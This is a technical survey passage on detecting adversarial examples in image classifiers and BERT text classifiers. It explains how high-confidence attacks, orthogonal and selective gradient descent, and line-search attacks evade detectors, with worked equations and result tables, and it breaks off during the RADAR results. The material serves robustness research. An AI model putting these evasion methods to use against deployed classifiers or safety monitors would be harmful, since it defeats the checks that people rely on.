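Rottmann and colleagues found that counter-attacks detect strong attacks more reliably than weak ones, because an attacker who minimises the change more thoroughly ends closer to the boundary. This conclusion depends on $\kappa$ being zero, the value they used in both the theory and the small experiment that tested it. With a larger $\kappa$, the attack ends where the margin equals $\kappa$, so the first step of the proof no longer holds. In the linear example, the counter-attack distance then approaches $\kappa/20$ instead of zero. A detector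 that flags distances below 0.25, half the distance for the original input, would miss every example made with $\kappa$ above 5.

They left the confidence parameter to future work and expected the attack's efficiency to remain noticeable. That is plausible for a small $\kappa$, but if $\kappa$ matches the margins of genuine images, distance alone would probably do little to distinguish adversarial images from genuine ones. A still larger $\kappa$ puts the image unusually far from the boundary, so the defender would also need an upper limit on distance, much like a logit ceiling.

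### Blur and dropout against high-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner tested a 3 × 3 blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood, on adversarial examples made without accounting for the defence. After blurring, 80% of the low-confidence examples, which had an average L2 distortion of 2.05, were no longer adversarial. Carlini and Wagner had to triple the distortion to keep the examples adversarial after blurring.

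This is a form of transfer. Carlini and Wagner point out that blurring the input is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network, so the blurred classifier is a second model. The measured factor of three is about what the linear example gives if the blur removes two-thirds of the adversarial change's effect.

The blur raises the distortion the attack needs on an MNIST digit from 2 to about 6. The larger distortion is much easier to see, so a defender might accept the blur as partial protection. However, it protects only against an attacker who doesn't include the blur in the attack.

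Their other test used dropout, a training method that randomly sets some of a network's units to zero. Feinman and colleagues had proposed leaving it on after training and running the network repeatedly on the same image. The detector's score is the total variance of the predicted probabilities over the runs:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\|F_i(x)\|_2^2 - \left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}F_i(x)\right\|_2^2$$

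Here $F_i(x)$ is the vector of probabilities from run $i$. Carlini and Wagner used $L = 30$ runs, switched off each unit with probability 0.5, and rejected images with a score above 0.02, which is a strict threshold. In a two-class problem, if 29 runs assign probability 1 to one class and the remaining run assigns probability 1 to the other, the score is 0.064 and the detector rejects the image. If the remaining run instead assigns probability 0.5 to each class, the score is 0.016 and the detector accepts the image.

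On MNIST, the detector caught 96% of the adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, with a false alarm rate below 1%. It caught only 75% of high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, even though the attacker did not try to evade it.

The comparison changes the attack as well as the confidence, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is due to $\kappa$. JSMA stops near the boundary, but the fast gradient sign method can produce confident errors too. Dropout remained clearly useful against an oblivious attack, and it did much better on CIFAR-10, where it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner examples.

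Higher confidence doesn't always help an attacker evade MagNet. This defence uses autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce clean images. It can reject an image that its autoencoder reproduces badly, or one whose predicted probabilities change after reconstruction. These two checks may explain why Hsu and colleagues found MagNet weakest at moderate values of $\kappa$. Raising $\kappa$ makes the label less likely to change after reconstruction, but it also adds distortion that makes the image harder to reproduce. Carlini and Wagner also broke MagNet in 2017, but they designed their attack around its autoencoders, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

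### ML-LOO and mixed confidence

The simplest version of ML-LOO sets one pixel at a time to zero and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. It then measures the spread of these falls across pixels by their interquartile range. On CIFAR-10, *ML-LOO* found a wider spread for most adversarial images than for genuine ones, and suggests that attacks may push images into an unstable part of the input space.

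Softmax saturation may explain much of this. If removing a pixel lowers the margin by 0.1 in a two-class problem, the probability falls by 0.025 for an image at the boundary, but by only about 0.000005 for an image with a margin of 10. A wide spread would then be another sign of low confidence, and a confident adversarial image would not have one. In fact, the simple version also failed when the confidence varied.

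The full detector therefore repeats the measurement for units in the middle layers, where the outputs don't pass through the softmax. The reasoning is that a small change to the image alters the network's internal values gradually across layers, so earlier layers may still show evidence for both classes even if the last layer strongly favours one. A logistic regression combines the measurements.

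The experiment on varied confidence compared ML-LOO with LID and two other detectors, Mahalanobis and KD+BU, on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis detector fits a normal distribution to each class's hidden-layer outputs and measures how far an image's outputs are from the nearest distribution. KD+BU combines dropout uncertainty with kernel density, a measure of how close an image's hidden-layer output is to those of training images with the same label. All four detectors were trained on 1,000 adversarial images with various $\kappa$ values between 1 and 29, along with the originals. The first column of results comes from the paper's standard experiment, which used the same ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack for training and test images. The figures are AUROC values, so 0.5 is chance.

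| Detector | Standard experiment | Mixed training, tested at $\kappa = 0$ | Mixed training, tested on mixed $\kappa$ | Mixed training, tested at $\kappa = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| LID | 0.990 | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.962 | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.995 | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

Every detector that had done well in the standard experiment did worse on adversarial examples with mixed confidence. At a 5% false-positive rate, ML-LOO detected 42% of these examples, the Mahalanobis detector 14%, and LID 6%, barely above the 5% expected from flagging images at random.

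The high-confidence examples were easier to detect than those at $\kappa = 0$, whereas a test based only on closeness to the boundary would find them harder to detect. One likely reason is that $\kappa = 50$ puts confidence far above the range of genuine images, while the mixed setting is designed to imitate that range. Raising $\kappa$ to 50 also increases the distortion, which may leave stronger traces in the middle layers. An attacker who wants to avoid these detectors should therefore aim for ordinary confidence, not the highest possible.

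The results at $\kappa = 0$ depend heavily on training. KD+BU has identical scores in the first two columns, which suggests that the standard experiment also used $\kappa = 0$. If so, LID's score fell from 0.990 to 0.445 on the same kind of image only because its training examples had different margins. Low-confidence images have features that LID can detect, but a detector trained on higher-confidence examples relies on the wrong ones.

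The pattern was similar for PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. After training on this mixture, LID had an AUROC of 0.578 at a budget of about 1/255 and 0.935 at about 8/255, while ML-LOO had 0.767 and 0.996. However, a larger PGD budget raises both the confidence and the permitted distortion.

Another experiment in *ML-LOO* trained the detectors only on ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples and tested them on other attacks. The AUROC values divide neatly according to where each attack stops:

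| Attack in the test | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.991 | 0.964 | 0.994 |
| JSMA | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| PGD | 0.763 | 0.818 | 0.879 |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.610 | 0.730 | 0.796 |

Boundary Attack is a black-box method that uses only predicted labels to find a nearby misclassified image. Like DeepFool and JSMA, it stops close to the decision boundary, whereas PGD and the fast gradient sign method use a fixed perturbation budget. *ML-LOO* interprets the results as a sign that attacks share common features. A simpler explanation is that the detectors had mostly learned to recognise images near the boundary. All three detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.958 against PGD after training on PGD examples, so PGD images weren't inherently harder to detect.

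### Far-boundary examples in text

Text classifiers have the same problem. A typical attack replaces words or characters until the predicted label changes and then stops. Yin, Li and colleagues (*ADDMU*, 2022) noticed that detectors mostly caught examples whose top two classes had similar probabilities. They made "far-boundary" examples by continuing the search until the wrong label's probability reached 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset. They chose these thresholds to match the average confidence on genuine text.

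For a classifier with two classes, a probability of 0.9 is a margin of only 2.2, but that was enough to weaken the detectors considerably. The table shows the share of adversarial examples the detectors caught at a 10% false-alarm rate, with BERT classifying film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. The attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones.

| Detector | Ordinary examples | Far-boundary examples |
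|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 64.0% | 31.2% |
| RDE | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| DIST | 64.0% | 20.7% |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% |

RDE estimates how common an example's hidden-layer output is among clean texts of the same class, and DIST compares distances to the nearest texts of different classes. Neither beat the maximum softmax probability by much on ordinary examples, which suggests that much of what they detected may have been low confidence.

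RDE and DIST perform well above chance on far-boundary examples, although Yin and colleagues describe them as worse than random guessing. They base this on the F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial examples caught with the share of alarms that are correct. RDE's F1 score was 45.0, and they took 50 as the level of random guessing. But a detector that flags texts at random, with a 10% false-alarm rate on a balanced test, has an F1 score of only about 17. RDE's AUROC was also still 81.5%. Both detectors did suffer a serious drop, losing about half or more of their detections at the 10% false-alarm threshold.

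ADDMU measures uncertainty in two ways. It runs the classifier ten times with dropout and calculates how much the probabilities vary. It also hides random words in the text, up to 100 times, and calculates the average drop in the original label's probability. ADDMU converts both results into p-values by comparing them with results for clean texts, then combines the p-values. The prediction for an adversarial text can have a high probability and still depend on a few words, so hiding words may expose the text as adversarial.

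ADDMU's advantage varies. Yin and colleagues report that it keeps more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary examples, which is roughly right for the AUROC but not for the detection rate, which fell from 73.3% to 50.5% against TextBugger on SST-2. Extra confidence also doesn't always hurt the simpler detectors. Against BAE, another word-level attack, RDE detected 65.2% of ordinary examples and 66.4% of far-boundary ones on Yelp reviews.

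The extra search gave attackers higher-confidence examples with little loss in text quality. On a 1-to-5 scale of how well the SST-2 examples preserved the original meaning, people rated ordinary attacks 3.96 and far-boundary ones 3.90.

### When low-confidence training is enough

Some detectors catch high-confidence adversarial examples after training only on barely misclassified ones. Carlini and Wagner found this for two detectors on MNIST, although they give no figure for it. Grosse and colleagues' detector adds an extra "adversarial" class to the classifier, while Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network trained to tell adversarial images from genuine ones. After training on Carlini-Wagner examples, the first detector caught 98.5% of new ones and the second caught 98%.

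These detectors can learn any pattern that the attack leaves in an image, so they don't have to measure closeness to the boundary. This is unusually easy on MNIST, because the top two rows of pixels are black in 99.9% of the images and attacks often change such pixels. Carlini and Wagner traced the success of another detector on MNIST to this peculiarity. If the two networks used the same clue, a higher $\kappa$ would only make their task easier, since it requires a larger change to the image.

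The result probably doesn't carry over to photographs. On CIFAR-10, the same kinds of detector needed a 40% false-alarm rate to catch 70% of the adversarial images. Similarly, kernel density detected Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical of their class than the originals did.

### What a fair test has to vary

A test at $\kappa = 0$ can't distinguish a detector of adversarial changes from a detector of low confidence. If the test uses only a very high $\kappa$, the detector may instead be responding to extreme logits or a large distortion. Tests are most informative at values of $\kappa$ in between, where adversarial and genuine images have similar margins. The random $\kappa$ in *ML-LOO* and the probability limits in *ADDMU* are both meant to achieve this, and both exposed weaknesses that the standard tests had missed.

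When a detector learns from adversarial examples, testers have to vary the confidence of the training and test examples separately, which gives nine combinations of low, mixed and high confidence. The Carlini-Wagner experiments in *ML-LOO* cover training on mixed confidence and testing on all three levels, and probably training and testing on low confidence. They omit training on low confidence and testing on high. Carlini and Wagner tried that combination on MNIST, and it is the one a defender is most likely to face after testing only with default settings.

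The attack should stay the same while the confidence changes. Otherwise, as in the dropout comparison, the effect of the margin can't be separated from the effect of a different pattern of changes. Even with one attack, a higher $\kappa$ increases the distortion, so a useful control would add random noise of the same length to genuine images. If the detector flags those as well, it is mainly reacting to the size of the change. For text, someone also needs to check that the correct answer hasn't changed. On SST-2, human raters judged that 59.7% of the BAE examples ADDMU missed had the opposite sentiment to the original, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. In one missed example, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad".

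The false-alarm rate matters as much as the choice of $\kappa$. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many adversarial examples a detector catches when it flags 1% of genuine inputs. At that rate, ML-LOO caught only 25% of the mixed-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, though its AUROC of 0.840 suggests a much more usable detector. LID caught 1%, the same as chance.

Work from 2026 has only partly adopted such tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares attacks but changes their confidence and pattern together. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* recommends running both a standard and an adaptive attack, but a tester who does so could run each at a single confidence level and miss the range where the detector fails.

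## Attacks that optimise against classifier and detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector has to meet two requirements with the same image. The classifier must give it the wrong label, and the detector must accept it. Write $m$ for the margin and $s$ for the detector's score, and suppose the detector rejects every image with a score of zero or more. The attacker then needs a change $\delta$ such that

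$$m(x+\delta) > 0, \qquad s(x+\delta) < 0, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

With no detector, a fixed-budget attack can make misclassification its objective and enforce the only remaining condition, the limit on distortion, by clipping. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that this method fails once there is a detector. Fooling the classifier and evading the detector both depend on complicated nonlinear functions, and only one of these two conditions can become the objective.

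The attacker therefore has to combine the two requirements. Many detectors have seemed strong because the first attack tried against them combined the requirements badly.

### The detector as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers in their 2017 study. For most of the adaptive attacks, they used their L2 attack and changed only the function it attacks.

Attacking the detector by Grosse and colleagues required no new function, because its "adversarial" class is part of the classifier. If the network labels an image "7", it has not labelled it "adversarial", so the attacker can run the ordinary targeted attack on the defended network. The detector had caught 98.5% of the examples made without knowledge of it, but the adaptive attack succeeded every time. The average L2 distortion on MNIST rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

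Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network, so Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier. If the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z_i$, and the detector has a single logit $D$ that is positive for suspicious images, the combined function is

$$G_i = \begin{cases} Z_i & \text{for } i \le N \\ (D+1)\,\max_j Z_j & \text{for } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

If the classifier's highest logit is positive, the extra class gets the highest score when $D$ is positive, and the classifier's own top class gets it when $D$ is negative. The attacker can therefore treat $G$ as an ordinary classifier with $N+1$ classes.

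Suppose the target class has a logit of 10 and the runner-up has 4, so the classifier's margin is 6. If $D = 0.2$, the extra class scores 12, the combined margin is −2 and the attack continues. If $D = -0.3$, the extra class scores 7 and the combined margin is 3. Once the target leads the other ordinary classes, its lead over the extra class is $-D$ times its logit. In the combined function, the confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets by how much the image must pass both tests. Here, $\kappa = 5$ would require $D$ to be −0.5 or lower, which means the detector gives the image a probability of at most 38% of being adversarial.

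Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear, so a single trade-off constant $c$ can work for the whole search. Logits work better than probabilities in the original attack for the same reason.

The same function defeated the detector by Metzen and colleagues, which takes its input from the classifier's inner layers. The detector had caught 99% of images made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. It caught only 81% of those made with the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, which is not designed to evade the detector, and its false-alarm rate was 28%.

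### The detector as an extra loss term

For the kernel density detector, which rejects images that look untypical of their predicted class, Carlini and Wagner added a second loss:

$$\min_\delta\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\big(f(x+\delta) + \ell_2(x+\delta)\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \text{KDE}(x') - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $f$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner loss, KDE is the density, and $\tau$ is the median of $-\log \text{KDE}$ over the training images. The second loss is zero once the adversarial image looks more typical than half of the training images. Like $f$, it has a floor, so the attack gains nothing by making the image look even more typical.

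The attack first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector would usually catch, and then started from that image to minimise both losses. This let Carlini and Wagner use a different $c$ in each phase.

A poor loss can easily make a defence look good, as it did with the dropout detector, which rejects images whose probabilities vary too much over repeated runs. Carlini and Wagner first turned this variance into an extra class, as they had with Gong's detector, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. The variance comes from softmax probabilities, whose gradients range over many orders of magnitude, so no value of $c$ worked well.

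They then dropped the variance from the loss altogether. They drew $K$ copies of the network, each with its own fixed set of missing units, and minimised the sum of the ordinary losses:

$$f'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} f_j(x')$$

If every copy gives the image the target label, a new random copy will probably do so too, and the variance will be small. This attack fooled the classifier and the detector 98% of the time.

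### What the detectors cost the attacker

The table gives the average L2 distortion of the adaptive attacks for the detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked with these methods.

| Detector | Dataset | No detector | Adaptive attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse, extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Gong, separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Metzen, inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
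| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | not given | 1.1 | about fivefold |
| 3 × 3 blur | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |

The blur result shows most clearly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. An attacker who ignored the blur had to triple the distortion, but one who treated the blur as the network's first layer needed no extra distortion.

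Dropout was the most effective of the ten defences. On MNIST, it pushed the distortion close to the point where people notice it, as kernel density did. On CIFAR-10, the changes stayed invisible despite the large increase in distortion. Carlini and Wagner reported that increase as only 95% in their first preprint, so the published figure is much more favourable to the defence. They attribute the extra distortion to the need for transferability, since an image that fools every random copy of a network has to be about as robust as one that fools an unknown network.

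The other detectors relied on statistical tests, and several failed without any adaptive attack. One tests whether whole sets of images come from the same source. It could not distinguish 100 adversarial MNIST images from genuine ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000. Another applies principal component analysis to the network's hidden layers, re-expressing the data as components ordered by how much they vary. Its first stage caught 62% of adversarial MNIST images, with 37% false alarms.

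Hendrycks and Gimpel had applied the same analysis to the pixels and found that the last components contributed more to adversarial images than to ordinary ones. An attacker can avoid this difference by changing only the first components. Bhagoji and colleagues removed the later components before classification. Their best network kept 25 components and was nearly three times harder to fool than the same type of network with all 784. But that was a weak baseline, since almost any ordinary convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool than even their best network.

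### When one loss goes too far

In the earlier sections, over-optimisation meant pushing the classifier's logits further than needed to produce a wrong label. An adaptive attack can also over-optimise by fooling either the classifier or the detector by far more than necessary while still failing to fool the other.

An attack on a classifier and detector together can use up its limited distortion on fooling one while failing to fool the other, which Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. The usual adaptive attack minimises the classifier's loss plus the detector's score multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too large, the attack keeps lowering the detector's score and never changes the label. If $\lambda$ is too small, the classifier assigns the wrong label with very high confidence, but the detector rejects the image.

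A two-dimensional version of the linear example makes this concrete. As before, the margin starts at −10. It rises by 20 for each unit of change in the first coordinate, and the second coordinate doesn't affect it. The detector's score starts at −1, rises by 8 per unit of the first coordinate and falls by 6 per unit of the second:

$$m = -10 + 20\,\delta_1, \qquad s = -1 + 8\,\delta_1 - 6\,\delta_2$$

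Moving the image directly towards the wrong label also raises its detector score. At $\delta = (0.5, 0)$ the image reaches the decision boundary, but its score is 3, which is above the detector's limit. The shortest change that reaches both the decision boundary and the detector's limit is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with a length of 0.71.

The attacker has a budget of 0.9, which is more than enough, and maximises $m - \lambda s$. Because both terms are linear, the attack uses the whole budget in one direction.

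| $\lambda$ | Final change | Margin | Detector score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.40) | 6.1 | 3.0 | wrong label, rejected |
| 1.5 | (0.60, 0.67) | 2.0 | −0.3 | success |
| 2 | (0.28, 0.85) | −4.3 | −3.8 | accepted, correct label |

The attack works only if $\lambda$ lies between about 1.47 and 1.67. The attacker doesn't know this range in advance, and it differs from image to image. In a real network the right weight can also change during the search, so a value that works at the end may be wrong at the start. Choosing $c$ in the original Carlini-Wagner attack poses the same difficulty, but here the attacker has a second loss to balance.

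### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues removed the weight that balances the classifier and detector losses. In their first method, selective gradient descent, each step follows the classifier's gradient if the image doesn't yet have the target label, and the detector's gradient if it does. The attack therefore takes no steps to push the classifier further towards the target label once the image has it.

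Selective steps can still partly cancel each other. In the example, a step of length 0.05 that raises the margin moves the image by $(0.05, 0)$, and one that lowers the detector's score moves it by $(-0.04, 0.03)$. Most of the second step goes backwards along the first coordinate, which undoes progress on the label. The image zigzags along the decision boundary and takes 45 steps to meet both requirements.

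The second method, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the conflicting part of each step. Picture the detector's score as height on a map. Its gradient points straight uphill, and anyone who walks at right angles to it stays at the same height. So before taking a step to raise the margin, the attack subtracts the part of that step that lies along the detector's gradient:

$$u = \nabla m - \frac{\nabla m \cdot \nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|^2}\,\nabla s$$

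In the example, $\nabla m = (20, 0)$ and $\nabla s = (8, -6)$. Subtracting the part of $\nabla m$ along $\nabla s$, which is $(12.8, -9.6)$, leaves $(7.2, 9.6)$. A move in this direction raises the margin by 12 per unit of length and doesn't change the detector's score. When the label is already wrong but the detector flags the input, the attack starts from the step that lowers the score, $(-8, 6)$, and removes its part along $\nabla m$. The resulting step, $(0, 6)$, doesn't change the margin.

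With steps of 0.05, the orthogonal attack succeeds after 17 steps. The score stays at −1 the whole way, and no weight needs tuning.

However, the orthogonal attack takes a longer route. It ends at a distance of 0.85, compared with 0.79 for the selective attack, because it never uses the slack that the detector allows. With a budget of 0.8, only the selective attack would succeed. Real gradients also change from place to place, so an orthogonal step keeps the other quantity only approximately constant. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction gives zero and the attack has no direction to step in.

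Putting a floor on each loss also prevents waste. If the classifier's term stops falling at a small positive margin and the detector's term stops falling just below its threshold, going further doesn't reduce the loss. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack on the kernel density detector had such floors, but a plain sum of cross-entropy losses does not.

### Four more detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken:

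- The **honeypot** defence trains the classifier with hidden weaknesses, in the hope that attackers will find those first. It rejects images whose internal activations resemble the ones that a planted weakness produces.
- **Dense Layer Analysis** trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's activations.
- The **Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector** compares the classifier with a second one that first applies a wavelet transform, on the theory that adversarial images lie near sharply curved parts of the decision boundary.
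- The **steganalysis** detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique for finding messages hidden in images.

They tested the first three on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced this label and evaded the detector. In each pair, the first figure applies when the detector rejects 5% of genuine images and the second when it rejects 50%. The budgets are L-infinity limits of 0.01 and 0.031, or about 2.5 and 8 grey levels.

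| Detector | Earlier attacks, as reported | Orthogonal, 0.01 | Selective, 0.01 | Orthogonal, 0.031 | Selective, 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100 / 93 | 99.8 / 50.5 | 100 / 92 | 99.6 / 62.8 |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37.4 / 16.3 | 83 / 44.1 | 100 / 71.8 | 100 / 86.5 |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 93.1 / 76.6 | 91.1 / 49.1 | 100 / 98.4 | 100 / 88.6 |
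| Steganalysis | 3% | 98.8 / 54 | not tested | 100 / 62 | not tested |

At the larger budget and a 5% false-alarm rate, the attacks completely defeated all four defences. But the claim of total defeat doesn't hold at the smaller budget, where the better attack failed 17% of the time against Dense Layer Analysis. The paper's text also gives the honeypot attack a success rate above 99.9% at a 50% false-alarm rate, while its results show 92% to 93%.

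A detector that rejects half of all genuine images is useless, so the figures at a 50% false-alarm rate matter mainly as a very strict test of the attack. Carlini and Wagner had already applied that standard in 2017, aiming for attacks that a detector could catch no better than by random guessing. A practical defender would probably need a false-alarm rate well below 1%.

Orthogonal steps did much better against the honeypot at a 50% false-alarm rate, but selective steps did much better against Dense Layer Analysis. The orthogonal attack's longer route may have hurt it against Dense Layer Analysis, since the gap there was widest at the small budget.

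The steganalysis result is also narrower than the others. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector with a small neural network instead of the original group of classifiers, and left out its more elaborate pixel statistics. They showed that an attack can imitate the simpler statistics the defence was based on, but they didn't attack the complete original detector.

### A detector that wants stability and closeness

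Raising $\kappa$ makes an adversarial image stable under noise but also takes it further from the boundary. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, built a detector to exploit this. It makes two demands of every image:

1. The predicted probabilities must hardly change when the detector adds random noise.
2. A gradient attack must need only a few steps to change the label, both to a chosen class and to any other class.

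Genuine photographs pass both tests. Almost every photograph has misclassified images very close to it, and an attack that follows the gradient finds them quickly, but they occupy so little of the surrounding space that random noise almost never hits one. Yu and colleagues expected adversarial images to fail at least one test, because noise would change the classifier's answer for images just past the boundary, and a second attack would need too many steps to move images out from deep inside the wrong class's region.

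A test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs confirmed the conflict. An attack that ignored the detector failed the noise test. With an added term for stability under noise, the attack produced images that were as stable as genuine ones after about 100 steps of the attack. At almost the same point, the number of steps needed to change those images' label began to rise above the normal range.

Their adaptive attack then minimised the sum of four losses. One produced the wrong label, one rewarded stability, and two rewarded images whose label would change after a single gradient step. The first loss was designed to prevent over-optimisation. It aimed for the original photograph's probabilities with those of the correct class and the target swapped, rather than a target probability of 1. The classifier would then assign the wrong label about as much confidence as it had assigned the correct one on the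 original photograph.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, enough to distort the picture visibly, the detector still caught at least 49% of these images at a 20% false-alarm rate, and at least 26% at a 10% rate. Feature squeezing caught almost none. The attacker seemed to face a trade-off between evading the noise test and evading the targeted distance test. With a small step size, the noise test caught 59% of the images from one attack and the targeted distance test caught 21%. With a step size ten times larger, they caught 7% and 72%.

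### Walking back towards the boundary

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, doubted that any optimiser could minimise four such losses at once. They also noticed that the attack did much better with the Carlini-Wagner loss than with cross-entropy, although results with the two usually differ by only a few percentage points.

The gap arose because the version of PGD in the published code didn't take the sign of the gradient or otherwise rescale it. The cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or smaller when the classifier is confident and close to 1 when it is unsure, so step sizes varied enormously. The detector used the same code to count steps, so the count was a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues thought that the defence would probably have worked better with standard PGD, but left open how much better.

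Their own attack doesn't combine any losses:

1. Run 100 steps of standard PGD to get a high-confidence adversarial example $x'$.
2. Draw a straight line from $x'$ back to the original image $x$.
3. Test a point on the line. If it is stable under noise but too far from the boundary, move towards the original. If it is close to the boundary but unstable, move away from the original.
4. Repeat, halving the interval each time, until a point passes both tests. If a point fails both, start again with a new $x'$.

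The linear example shows why such a point can exist. PGD with a budget of 2 ends at a margin of 30, which is 1.5 from the boundary. The original image is 0.5 from the boundary on the other side. Halfway along the line back to the original, the distortion is 1 and the margin is 10, so the adversarial image is as stable and as close to the boundary as the original. A linear classifier always has such a point. The defence depended on real networks differing enough from linear ones that the two acceptable stretches of the line would not overlap.

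Within the original budgets, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The conflict that Yu and colleagues had measured between fooling the classifier and evading the detector came from their optimiser, which made progress on one at the expense of the other.

The search is simple because it adjusts only one number, the position on the line. It needs no gradient from the detector, so it works even though a count of steps has none. The search had to be fine, because testing 1,000 evenly spaced points sometimes missed a solution. The attacker uses over-optimisation deliberately, first over-optimising the image and then reducing the excess confidence until the image looks ordinary.

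Tramèr and colleagues broke Roth and colleagues' log-odds test with a feature adversary, another method that controls confidence. The attacker picks a genuine image of a different class and changes the original until its internal representation in the network matches that of the chosen image. Because the goal is to match a genuine image, the optimisation does not favour extreme logits.

### Why a published adaptive attack is not enough

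Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences, nearly all from papers that had included an adaptive attack. They still got past all of the defences, mostly with simpler attacks than those in the papers. They recommend losses in which a better value always means a more successful attack. Many of the losses they examined lacked this property, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a successful attack.

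One of these defences, by Yin and colleagues, had seemed likely to hold. They trained a separate detector for each class, using adversarial examples. When the classifier predicts "cat", the cat detector decides whether to accept the image. Yin and colleagues tested the defence with an adaptive attack that first produced a wrong label and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes. The attack could therefore raise the dog detector's score when the classifier predicted "cat", which would not get the image accepted.

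Tramèr and colleagues fixed a target class from the start. They raised its margin only until it reached a small $\kappa$, then switched to raising the score of that class's detector. A larger margin would not have helped, because the defence did not use the classifier's confidence. The attack follows the principle that Bryniarski and colleagues named selective gradient descent a year later.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the new attack reduced robust accuracy from the reported 30% to 11%. A second version of Yin and colleagues' defence used the detectors' scores directly to classify inputs, and its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point. The defence did stop some attacks, but it was much weaker than reported, and ordinary adversarial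 training did better than the second version.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. In its existing form, it couldn't be applied to detectors. Bryniarski and colleagues were more hopeful that automated tools could use orthogonal steps, but warned against applying the method blindly to new defences.

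### How much the attacker has to know

The attacks above assume full access to the detector, but a defender might reply that real attackers rarely have it and that detection does well against oblivious attackers, who know the classifier but not the detector. At a 5% false-alarm rate and a budget of 0.03, Yu and colleagues' detector caught about 98% of images from such attackers on ImageNet. At a budget of 0.1, it caught 90% of the PGD images and 57% of those made with the Carlini-Wagner loss.

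Hiding the detector's weights protects it much less than hiding its existence. Carlini and Wagner gave an attacker half of the MNIST training data and the defender the other half. The attacker trained a copy of Grosse's defended network, made images that fooled the copy, and tried them on the real one. This worked 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3. Without a detector, the success rate was the same and the distortion was 5.1, so most of the distortion came from attacking an unknown network rather than from evading the detector.

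The other detectors gave similar results:

- For kernel density, an attacker with 5% of the training data did as well as one with full access.
- For dropout, 90% of the examples transferred to a separately trained network. Raising the distortion by 15% increased this to 98%.
- For Metzen's detector, with the classifier known to the attacker, 84% of low-confidence examples transferred between two copies of the detector. High-confidence examples transferred 98% of the time, with 28% more distortion.

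In all these cases the attacker knew what type of detector to expect and had similar data. Keeping the detection method secret could still help, but only until it leaks.

### Training the detector on adaptive attacks

A defender can also train on adaptive attacks. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, call their version RADAR. It leaves the classifier unchanged and trains the detector, a separate network that labels images as genuine or adversarial. The detector trains first on ordinary PGD examples, then for 20 more rounds on orthogonal attacks that target the classifier and the current detector together.

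The experiments covered six detector networks with a budget of 16/255, and the table gives averages over the six. The success rate is the share of attacks that fooled both the classifier and the detector, with the detector set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ImageNet, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on PGD, before RADAR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC on orthogonal attacks, before | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
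| AUROC on orthogonal attacks, after | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
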